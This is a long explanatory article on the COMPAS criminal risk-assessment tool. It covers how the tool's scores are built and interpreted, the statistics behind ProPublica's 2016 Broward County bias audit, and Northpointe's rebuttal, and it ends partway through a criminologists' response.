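# The COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm and the Dispute over Its Fairness

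## What COMPAS is and how a risk score is judged

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those defendants did over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled higher-risk, and that white defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled low-risk. The software's maker, Northpointe (renamed equivant in 2017), reanalysed the data and rejected the charge of racial bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company maintains that the scores are equally accurate for both races. The two sides used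 the same records but disagreed about which measure should be equal for Black and white defendants. Researchers later proved that the two measures generally cannot both be equal when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending.

### From treatment planning to the courtroom

Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998, according to its manual for officials who use the tool, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The company has also given the year as 1996, in equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, an article about a later version. Northpointe intended COMPAS for prisons, probation offices and parole boards, which had large caseloads and wanted a quick, consistent way to decide how closely to supervise each person and which problems to work on. So one half of COMPAS estimates risk, and the other profiles needs that staff might help with, such as drug treatment, housing or a job.

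In its 2016 ruling on COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court likewise said the tool was originally meant to help the state's corrections department place people, manage them and plan their treatment. The court observed that risk assessment had since moved from supervision into sentencing, where it fits less easily because a sentence has several purposes and only some of them concern reoffending. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) is a handbook for using the tool in a presentence investigation (PSI), the background report that a judge reads before passing sentence. For bail decisions, Northpointe built a separate scale to predict missed court dates and new felony arrests before trial, using a study of felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. Rodà (2025) lists pretrial release, sentencing and parole as the decisions that COMPAS informs.

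A wrong score does much more harm at a bail hearing than in a treatment plan. In a treatment plan, a high score gets a person more attention from a caseworker and perhaps a place on a programme, but at a bail hearing it may help to keep the same person in jail.

### From answers to a score

Staff fill in the COMPAS form using a person's criminal file, an interview and a self-report questionnaire. The full form has 137 questions, most of which aren't used to calculate the risk scores. In its 2018 reply to critics, *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant wrote that the great majority are needs factors and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only".

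Two scales are at the centre of the dispute. The general recidivism scale predicts any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and Northpointe names four main ingredients: prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The violent recidivism scale predicts new offences against persons. For this one the company printed a formula. In the guide every weight appears as the same letter *w*; with the weights numbered to keep them apart, it reads:

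violent risk = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Noncompliance here means trouble under earlier supervision, such as breaking the terms of probation. Northpointe set each weight by how strongly the factor was associated with new violent offences in its own study data. Because of the minus signs, the score falls as people get older and is lower for those first arrested later in life. Three of the five inputs are themselves scales, built from 9, 11 and 5 questions, which is why writers give such different counts of the inputs.

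Age strongly affects the violent risk score. Northpointe gives the example of a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for offenses such as assault, domestic violence and weapons charges. He scores 10, the maximum, on the history-of-violence scale. But his violent risk score is only 3 out of 10, because he was first arrested at 33 and has never broken the terms of supervision. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest can score high without ever having been arrested for violence. The violent risk score leaves out the current charge because the company found that it did not help predict later violence.

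Northpointe compares its risk scoring to car insurance, where a young man with poor credit may pay a high premium before he has ever had an accident. The company writes that its scales likewise identify groups of high-risk offenders, not "a particular high-risk individual". It tells agencies to expect staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten, and to override it when they have reason to.

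Race is not an input to COMPAS, as equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* stresses. Scores can still differ between racial groups because the violent score uses arrest history and employment, which can both differ on average between those groups.

### What a decile means

The weighted sum, or raw score, ran from −2.84 to 1.87 on the general scale in Northpointe's reference data. Such a number would mean little to a probation officer, so the software converts it to a decile score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, a fixed set of people whom the company or the agency has already assessed. Northpointe ranks the norm group's raw scores and divides them into ten parts of roughly equal size. A new person whose raw score falls in the lowest tenth gets a 1, and one in the highest tenth gets a 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10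 as high. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people, drawn from prisons, jails, parole and probation across the country, medium risk on the general scale begins just above a raw score of −0.4 and high risk just above 0.2.

A decile is a rank within the norm group. An 8 means that about seven tenths of the group had lower raw scores, not that the person has an 80 percent chance of reoffending, or any other particular chance. Northpointe explains in its guide that if the norm group happened to consist of very violent people, a low decile would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence.

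Each agency chooses its norm group, and changing the group can move a person to a different decile even if their answers stay the same. Northpointe offers eight groups, four for men and four for women. By default the software compares women with women and men with men, so sex affects the decile even though it does not appear in the printed formula. A report that EPIC, a privacy group, obtained through a records request compared Wisconsin's scores with the national composite. People under supervision in the community scored lower than the national group and prisoners scored higher, as one would expect when the national group includes both. The report recommended norms drawn from Wisconsin's own population, and in January 2016, after four years of statewide use of COMPAS, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections announced the change.

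A rank can still be useful. The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services followed 16,303 people who began probation in 2009. Each decile held about a tenth of them, and the rearrest rate rose with each higher decile.

### What the company keeps secret

The names of the inputs and the general form of the calculation are public, but the weights are not. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, a team of computer scientists used data from Florida to show that COMPAS scores do not seem to fall in a straight line with age, although the formula printed in Northpointe's guide implies that they do. Northpointe answered that the guide contains an informal description for practitioners and was never a technical specification. The team, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), replied, "It is an equation!" in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice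 Risk Scoring*. They took Northpointe's answer as a sign that the company does transform age in some unpublished way before applying the weight.

They have the better argument here, because a reader of the guide cannot tell that the equation is only a sketch, and researchers who took it literally would make mistakes. The company makes a stronger point when it says that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. But as Rudin and colleagues note, "agency" does not include the person being scored, and courts have had to decide whether excluding that person is lawful.

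### Who uses it now

Ten years after the ProPublica story, COMPAS is still in routine use. Staff in Wisconsin completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments between July 2024 and June 2025, and the state spent $1,156,321 on the software suite that contains it, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The state's prisons use the risk level to help decide who gets into which programme and how soon. Agents use it to guide how closely they supervise people in the community and how they respond when someone breaks a rule. The same software also handles presentence investigations.

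In New Mexico, the Bernalillo County jail uses COMPAS to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security within 72 hours of arrival. Severson (2026) examined 40,170 bookings there in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for the jail. The outcome studied was misconduct inside the jail, whereas the recidivism scales were built to predict reoffending. National figures are harder to find. Severson writes that COMPAS is used in "hundreds of jurisdictions", but cites publications from 2009 and 2019, so the number may well have changed.

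The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, now writes mostly about supervision. Its product page, *Risk Needs Assessments*, presents COMPAS as a nationally validated aid to case planning and programme referrals, and lists the people affected, from probation officers to treatment providers, without mentioning judges. The company also sells a shorter revision, COMPAS-R, with what it calls a "point-additive, transparent approach" to scoring. In its account of the revision, equivant says customers had asked for a tool whose weights were clear and easy to explain, which is close to what critics of the original had wanted.

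### Four numbers from one table

Researchers judge a risk score by checking who later reoffends, but they rarely observe reoffending itself. Nearly all studies of COMPAS count a new arrest or charge within two years, which misses crimes the police never solve and includes arrests of innocent people. The measured rate depends heavily on which event they count. Within two years of release, police had rearrested 43.7 percent of the people who left Wisconsin's prisons in the 2022 fiscal year, and courts had convicted 28.3 percent of a new crime.

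Suppose a county scores 100 people, waits two years and sorts them by label and outcome. "Higher risk" means a score of 5 or more, the cutoff ProPublica used. The figures are invented.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (5 to 10) | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Low risk (1 to 4) | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffended: 40 out of 100, or 40 percent.

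The false positive rate covers only the 60 people who did not reoffend. Eighteen of them had a higher-risk label, so the rate is 18/60, or 30 percent. The false negative rate covers only the 40 who did reoffend. Eight of them had a low-risk label, so the rate is 8/40, or 20 percent.

The positive predictive value starts from the label instead. Of the 50 people labelled higher risk, 32 reoffended, which gives 32/50, or 64 percent.

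Another measure is accuracy, the share of all labels that were correct. Here it is 74 percent, because the two cells where label and outcome agree hold 32 and 42 of the 100 people.

Error rates and predictive value are easy to confuse because the same 18 people count as mistakes in both, but the two measures divide by different groups. Those 18 are 30 percent of the people who did not reoffend and 36 percent of the people labeled higher-risk. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the first figure, which is the chance that someone like him is labeled higher-risk anyway. A judge cannot use that figure because she does not yet know who will reoffend. She knows only the label, so she wants to know how often people with that label reoffend.

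A fall in the base rate can lower the predictive value without changing the error rates or how the tool treats anyone. If a second, identical set of 60 people who do not reoffend is added, with 18 of them again labelled higher risk, the false positive rate is 36/120, still 30 percent, and the false negative rate does not change. But 68 people now carry the higher-risk label and only 32 of them reoffended, so the predictive value has dropped from 64 to 47 percent.

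Each of these numbers can be compared between groups as a test of fairness. ProPublica based its complaint on error-rate balance, which holds when the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Northpointe defended its scores using predictive parity, which holds when the groups have equal positive predictive values at a given cutoff.

### Calibration and AUC

A risk score is calibrated between groups when people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. If COMPAS's 1-to-10 scores are calibrated and half of the white defendants with a 6 reoffend, then half of the Black defendants with a 6 do too. Calibration is closely related to predictive parity, but *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a paper on racial bias in the scores, rightly lists them as separate criteria. Many writers treat them as the same thing. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a CUNY teaching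 case, describes equal predictive value as "also called calibration".

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the higher-risk label covers a range of scores and the mix can differ between groups. Suppose that in each of two groups, 50 percent of people with a 6 and 80 percent of people with a 9 reoffend, so the score is calibrated. In the first group, the label covers ten people with a 6 and thirty with a 9, and 29 of the 40 reoffend, or about 73 percent. In the second, it covers thirty people with a 6 and ten with a 9, and 23 of the 40 reoffend, or about 58 percent.

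The last measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), doesn't need a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Treating the two labels in the invented table as scores gives an example. Pairing each of the 40 reoffenders with each of the 60 non-reoffenders makes 2,400 pairs. The reoffender has the higher label in 1,344 of them (32 × 42), and the labels tie in 912. Counting half the ties gives 1,800 out of 2,400, an AUC of 0.75.

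Northpointe calls AUC values from 0.65 to 0.69 modest to moderate and those from 0.70 to 0.75 moderate to strong. In the seven studies it lists from Michigan, New York and California, COMPAS had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74, for outcomes that ranged from any arrest to a return to prison. AUC measures how well the scores rank people within a group. It doesn't measure how high the group's scores are overall, so two groups can have the same AUC while a much larger share of the non-reoffenders in one of them scores 5 or more.

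## ProPublica's 2016 audit of Broward County

Hardly anyone had checked criminal risk scores for racial bias when Julia Angwin, a technology reporter who later edited The Markup, first read about them in 2014. She recalls in the Markup newsletter *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) that she was shocked courts used such software. Also in 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder warned that the scores might be worsening racial disparities in the courts. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but it did not. Northpointe had reported in 2009 that COMPAS was about as accurate for Black men as for white men (67 and 69 percent), and researchers at Florida State University found similar results for Broward County in 2010. Neither study tested whether one group was more likely to get a higher-risk label by mistake.

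Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner published their findings in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* on 23 May 2016. Its subheading called the software "biased against blacks", and a companion article explained the method. Northpointe had already written to the reporters to dispute the results.

### Matching scores to arrests

ProPublica chose Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, because it is large and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office had adopted COMPAS in 2008 to reduce jail crowding without building another jail. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking to help judges identify who might safely be released before trial.

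At ProPublica's request, the sheriff provided the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people. The reporters dropped scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. To find out whether these people reoffended, they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. A misspelt name or wrong birth date could attach one person's record to another's score. The reporters found such errors in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases (3.75 percent), too few to account for the racial gaps they later reported. They also collected jail and prison records, because a person in custody has little chance to be arrested again.

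ProPublica defined recidivism much as Northpointe did. Northpointe's 2009 study had counted arrests that involved fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. ProPublica took this to mean a new offence that led to a jail booking, and mostly used the two-year window from Northpointe's guide. It did not count traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, or new charges for crimes committed before the defendant was scored.

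Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case that reruns the audit, points out that whether someone is charged also depends on where police patrol and whom prosecutors pursue, and that race probably affects both. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the racial difference in reoffending by an amount the audit cannot measure.

### Why there are three samples

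The audit reports results for 10,314, 7,214 and 6,172 people, which confuses many readers. The numbers differ because each analysis needed different information.

| People | Who they are | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 10,314 | Scored defendants, however long the follow-up | Survival model |
| 7,214 | Those who reoffended within two years or had a full two years at liberty | Two-by-two tables |
| 6,172 | The same, less those without a usable matching case | Regression |

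A two-by-two table must class each person as either arrested again within two years or not. Someone scored in December 2014 had only about 16 months of records by April 2016, so if he had no new arrest, nobody could know whether he would go two years without one. The code in D-Lab's *Chapter 4 Bias in the algorithm*, a rerun by a data centre at the University of California, Berkeley, shows that people were kept in the data if they had a new arrest within 730 days or if their records covered more than 730 days. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an error in how the two-year data were put together.

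The regression also required the charge each person faced when scored, so the reporters kept only people with an arrest or charge within 30 days of the COMPAS assessment. This rule and a few smaller filters removed another 1,042 people.

### The two-by-two tables

These are the counts for the general recidivism score, with "higher risk" again meaning 5 or more.

| Black defendants | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
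|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 |
| Low risk | 532 | 990 | 1,522 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| Low risk | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |
| Total | 966 | 1,488 | 2,454 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 45 percent. For white defendants, the rate was 23 percent (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 461 of 966 white defendants had a low-risk label (48 percent), compared with 532 of 1,901 Black defendants (28 percent).

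Northpointe later based its defence on numbers from the same tables. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent of white defendants (505 of 854) reoffended. The base rates of reoffending differed more, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

ProPublica took this way of counting errors from a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme. In that study, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that another risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African American men and 27.7 percent of white men as high risk.

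The gap in error rates persists at a higher cutoff. The reporters had counted medium scores as higher risk because Northpointe's guide says that medium and high scores interest supervision agencies. When they counted only scores of 8 to 10, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a gap that is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. The choice of sample also makes little difference. For the 6,172 people in the regression, Responsibly's *Demo*, part of the documentation for a fairness-auditing toolkit, gives false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 and 50 percent, respectively.

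The reporters were less careful when they described the tables in prose. In the article, ProPublica wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicts recidivism 61 percent of the time." That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of higher-risk labels that were correct. Of all labels, 65 percent were correct (4,716 of 7,214). The companion article originally said that COMPAS made mistakes with white and Black defendants at rates of 59 and 63 percent, but these are the shares of higher-risk labels that were correct. ProPublica has since corrected the sentence.

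ProPublica's tables support a serious finding, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled higher risk. The tables do not show that the labels overstated the risk of Black defendants compared with white ones. If the labels had done so, Black defendants would have reoffended less often than white defendants with the same label. They reoffended more often, by 63 to 59 percent among those labelled higher risk and by 35 to 29 percent among those labelled low risk. Yet ProPublica summarised its finding by writing that Black defendants "were often predicted to be at a higher risk" than they actually were, and in 2021 Angwin still wrote in The Markup that the algorithm overestimated the likelihood that Black defendants would be arrested and underestimated it for white defendants.

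### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

White defendants' scores cluster at the bottom of the scale, while Black defendants' scores are spread fairly evenly. In the sample of 6,172, Responsibly counts 605 white defendants with a score of 1 and 50 with a 10, compared with 365 and 227 of the 3,175 Black defendants. Differences in age or criminal record might explain this, so the reporters ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay fixed.

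The outcome was a COMPAS score of 5 or more. If *p* is the probability of getting one, and the terms for other racial groups are left out, the fitted model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 0.269 × number of prior offences + 1.308 × under 25 − 1.356 × over 45 + 0.221 × female − 0.311 × misdemeanour charge + 0.686 × reoffended within two years

Every characteristic except the number of prior offences counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. When all the values are zero, the defendant is a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His odds of a higher-risk score in the model are e^−1.526, or about 0.217, a probability of 17.9 percent.

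For a Black man who is otherwise identical, the model adds 0.477 to the logarithm of the odds. This multiplies the odds by e^0.477, or about 1.61, which is the odds ratio. His odds are now 0.350, a probability of 25.9 percent. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives about 1.45, which is the article's "45 percent more likely" to get a higher-risk score. The increase in probability is not 61 percent because odds and probabilities are different quantities.

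Zhang and Yu (1998), in *What’s the Relative Risk?*, proposed a formula that does the conversion in one step. They wrote it for medical studies, where researchers often misread odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. With *p*₀ for the starting probability, it reads:

relative risk = odds ratio / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × odds ratio)

D-Lab's *Chapter 2 Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)* applies the formula to the COMPAS data and gets 1.4528, which matches the published figure.

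The answer depends on the starting probability, though, and the article does not say so. If the two men each have five prior offences, the model puts the white man's chance of a higher-risk score at 45 percent and the Black man's at 57 percent, so the Black man is 26 percent more likely to get one. The odds ratio is 1.61 whether they have five prior offences or none. The article's figure of 45 percent more likely applies to people with no record and is too high for Black defendants in general. A later methods paper, *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*, warns that converting an odds ratio to a relative risk this way usually exaggerates an association when the outcome is common and the starting risk varies a lot between people. Both conditions hold here, since 45 percent of the sample had a higher-risk score.

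The last term in the model is unusual because nobody could have known, when COMPAS produced the score, whether the person would reoffend. Including it makes the model compare Black and white defendants who later had the same outcome. The regression therefore measures much the same thing as the error rates, but it also holds criminal record, age group, sex and type of charge equal. It does not test whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate.

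ProPublica's regression shows that the number of prior offences and the other listed characteristics, as the reporters measured them, do not fully explain the racial difference in scores. The article overstated this result when it said the test "isolated the effect of race". COMPAS does not use race, so the coefficient of 0.477 must come from inputs that differ by race and that the reporters' model omits or measures only roughly. Criminal associates and drug involvement are likely candidates, and computer scientists later challenged the model's handling of age.

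### How well the scores predict

ProPublica fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to judge overall accuracy, as Northpointe had in 2009. The model uses the time until an event, so it can include people with a short follow-up. At each point in time, it compares people who have not yet reoffended and estimates how much faster those in one risk category are reoffending than those in another. The reporters counted time from the day each person was scored until a new offence or 1 April 2016, whichever came first. They excluded time in custody, which split some people's histories into several periods, so the data has 13,344 rows for 10,314 people.

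People with high scores reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores, and people with medium scores at 2.2 times that rate. Northpointe's own study had found a high-to-low ratio of 5.6. The model's concordance, which is close to an AUC but accounts for timing, was 63.6 percent for the three categories and 66.4 percent for the ten deciles. ProPublica noted that both fall short of the 70 percent that Northpointe's study had cited as satisfactory. The scores predict reoffending better than chance, but they will often rank two people in the wrong order.

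By this measure COMPAS was equally accurate for both races, with a concordance of 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for Black defendants. The reporters then tested whether the rate of reoffending rose by the same proportion from low to high risk in each group. High-risk white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica called the difference "almost statistically significant" (p = 0.057) and concluded that the score performs differently for different races. Because the result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold, it is weak support for such a firm conclusion.

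The same model estimates that low-risk Black defendants reoffended at 1.32 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, and high-risk Black defendants at 1.09 times the rate of high-risk white defendants. The ratio of the high-risk rate to the low-risk rate is smaller for Black defendants because those labelled low risk reoffended comparatively often. D-Lab misreads the whole analysis as showing that COMPAS overpredicts Black defendants' recidivism.

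Among people with high scores, the reoffending rate differed more by sex than by race. Within two years, 61.2 percent of the men had reoffended, compared with 47.5 percent of the women. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but ProPublica reported that Broward County did not use it.

### The violent recidivism score

ProPublica called the score "remarkably unreliable" for predicting violent crime, because only 20 percent of the people labelled higher risk went on to commit such a crime. The reporters counted murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault as violent crimes.

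ProPublica's 20 percent figure is correct (389 of 1,986 people), and a judge who took the higher-risk label to mean that violence was likely would usually be wrong. But only 736 of the 6,454 people in the table were recorded as violent reoffenders, so even a perfect tool that labelled 1,986 people higher risk could have been right about at most 37 percent of them. People with the higher-risk label were about two and a half times as likely to reoffend violently as people with the low-risk label, 8 percent of whom did so. The concordance was 65.1 percent, slightly better than for the general score's three categories. The violent score therefore ranked people about as well as the general score did, and most of the difference between the general score's 61 percent and the violent score's 20 percent comes from the lower rate of violent reoffending.

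The errors showed the same racial pattern. Among people who did not reoffend violently, 38 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among those who did, 38 percent of Black defendants and 63 percent of white defendants had a low-risk label. These last figures rest on small numbers, since only 206 white defendants in the table reoffended violently. The article's other headline number, that Black defendants were 77 percent more likely to get a higher violence score, came from a regression on 4,020 people. Again, the percentage applies to a man with no prior offences, whose chance of such a score is about 10 percent if he is white and 17 percent if he is Black.

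### Borden, Prater and the other stories

ProPublica illustrated these statistics with the cases of two people. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, took a child's bicycle while a friend took a scooter. They dropped the items, worth $80 in total, when a woman shouted. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse. ProPublica printed three more pairs of people arrested for similar offences, and in each pair the person with the lower score reoffended.

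The stories illustrate what false positives and false negatives are, but they can't show how common either is. The reporters would have had plenty of such pairs to choose from, since a tool with a concordance of about 66 percent ranks roughly a third of pairs in the wrong order. Borden was also 23 years younger than Prater. In the reporters' regression, age was the strongest predictor of a higher score, and defendants under 25 were about 2.5 times as likely to get one as those aged 25 to 45. That effect is much larger than the effect of race, so the difference between Borden's and Prater's scores may owe more to her youth than to her race.

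The audit has little evidence on whether the scores kept anyone in jail. The judge in Borden's case, John Hurley, raised her bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail. He told the reporters that he did not remember the case and had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Across the county, people with higher scores stayed in jail somewhat longer before trial, but ProPublica acknowledged that they may also have been poorer and less able to pay their bond.

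The article's clearest example of a score changing a decision comes from Wisconsin. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail, and the two sides agreed on a plea deal. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. On appeal, Northpointe's founder Tim Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given originally without the COMPAS score.

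## Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's answer

In July 2016 Northpointe published its full reply, the 37-page report *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and the company's founder, Tim Brennan. They reanalysed ProPublica's data and concluded that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. They use "accuracy equity" to mean equal AUCs. The report's main argument is about how to count errors, though it also lists about a dozen technical complaints.

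### Model errors and target population errors

Northpointe calls false positive and false negative rates "model errors". It distinguishes them from "target population errors", which are the share of people labelled higher risk who did not reoffend and the share of people labelled low risk who did. The target population is the people an agency is about to score.

Northpointe argues that an agency needs the target population errors because nobody knows at the time of assessment who will reoffend. It concludes that the false positive rate is "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency."

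Northpointe's corrected table counts the same mistakes as shares of the people with each label. The table below sets its figures beside ProPublica's.

| Mistake | Counted as a share of | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk but did not reoffend | All who did not reoffend (ProPublica) | 23% | 45% |
| Labelled higher risk but did not reoffend | All labelled higher risk (Northpointe) | 41% | 37% |
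| Labelled low risk but did reoffend | All who reoffended (ProPublica) | 48% | 28% |
| Labelled low risk but did reoffend | All labelled low risk (Northpointe) | 29% | 35% |

Northpointe accused the reporters of presenting model errors as if they were target population errors. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied, "Not so." But in a second, plain-language reply the same month, ProPublica made this mistake. It wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23 percent of white defendants with similar scores. The correct figures for defendants labelled higher risk are 37 percent for black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, so the mistake reversed which group had the higher error rate.

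Northpointe is right that the false positive rate doesn't help an officer interpret a single score, but it goes too far in calling the rate useless to the officer's agency. The agency also has to decide whether to use the tool at all and what score should trigger closer supervision, and for those decisions it helps to know how many people who would not reoffend will get the higher-risk label. Northpointe's own report includes false positive rates in its tables of the trade-off at different cutoffs.

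### The gap among low scorers

The company's table shows racial gaps despite its claim of parity. Among people labelled higher risk, the gap is about 4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to nearly 8 points, so chance could just about explain it. Among people labelled low risk, the gap is 6 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 9, so chance is a poor explanation.

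Predictive parity, narrowly defined, concerns only the higher-risk label, and Northpointe's claim of parity roughly holds for that label. It does not hold for the low-risk label, since white defendants labelled low-risk had a 29 percent chance of reoffending and Black defendants with the same label had a 35 percent chance.

Part of the gap in reoffending between low-risk Black and white defendants comes from grouping four scores under one label. In the sample of 6,172, 43 percent of the low-risk white defendants had the lowest score, 1, compared with 27 percent of the low-risk Black defendants. About 22 percent of people with a 1 reoffended, according to *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, a reanalysis for the Washington Post by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016). If reoffending rates did not differ by race, either among people with a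 1 or among people with scores of 2 to 4, the different mix of scores would produce a gap of about 2 points, leaving some 4 points to explain.

The remaining difference runs in the opposite direction from the bias the reporters alleged, so it does not help ProPublica's case. Elements of Data Science's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that COMPAS seems biased in favour of Black defendants if one looks only at predictive values.

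Northpointe's evidence for accuracy equity was that the AUCs for the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.693 and 0.692. ProPublica objected that the company had smoothed the curves, a technique for continuous measurements, although decile scores are whole numbers, and that the smoothing hid differences between the races. The objection to the technique is fair, but smoothing hardly affects the AUCs. *Elements of Data Science* computed them from the unsmoothed scores and got 0.700 for white defendants and 0.695 for Black defendants. Equal AUCs are still limited evidence of fairness, because they compare people only within their own race.

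### The regression and the cutoff

Northpointe also objected to the regression behind ProPublica's "45 percent more likely" figure, calling it a "reverse" regression. A normal validation study uses the score to predict reoffending, whereas ProPublica used reoffending, among other things, to predict the score. The reporters answered that they wanted to know whether race was related to getting a high score after accounting for other differences, not to predict who would reoffend.

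That is a legitimate question, but the answer is weak evidence of bias, because people with the same outcome may have had very different risks. Suppose 100 people each have a 60 percent chance of reoffending and another 100 each have a 20 percent chance. About 40 of the first group and 80 of the second will not reoffend. ProPublica's model records the same outcome for all 120, though a good risk score should still rate the 40 higher than the 80. If a larger share of the 40 than of the 80 are Black, and the other variables do not fully capture the difference in risk, the remaining difference will appear in the model as an effect of race. An accurate score could therefore produce a result like ProPublica's.

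Another problem is that the reporters grouped ages into three broad bands, so their analysis treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* estimates that the raw general score falls by 0.056 for each year of age up to about 33. At that rate, six years would lower the score by about 0.34, more than half the width of the medium-risk band in Northpointe's national norm group. Since race and age are correlated in the Broward data, some of the effect of age could show up as an effect of race.

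"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" subtracts an estimate of age's effect from the COMPAS score, then tries to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely improved the predictions. In one type of model, the typical error fell from 0.533 to 0.524. The paper concludes that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. This weakens ProPublica's finding but does not refute it, because racial groups can differ modestly in their average scores even when knowing a person's race does little to improve the prediction of that person's score.

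Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. It did, because a lower cutoff always classifies at least as many people as higher risk. But the racial gap persists when only high scores count, as ProPublica pointed out in its reply. Northpointe also suggested that different norm groups might have shifted the line between low and medium. The reporters replied that they had used the labels defendants actually received, which is the right choice for a study of the labels' effects.

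Northpointe also complained, correctly, that ProPublica's survival data contained overlapping time periods for four of the 10,985 people with a violence score. The reporters acknowledged the mistake and said that removing the four cases would not change the results.

### The criminologists' rejoinder

In September 2016, the journal *Federal Probation* published a separate defence by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who said they were not advocating for COMPAS and did not endorse the use of risk scores at sentencing. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* argued that ProPublica had ignored the accepted way to test for bias. Its method came from educational and employment testing, where researchers have long asked whether the same exam score predicts the same performance for different groups.

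The method compares two lines, one for each race, that relate the score to the chance of reoffending. If the slopes differ, a one-point increase in the score corresponds to a larger change in that chance for one group than for the other. If the slopes match but the intercepts differ, one group reoffends more often than the other at every score.

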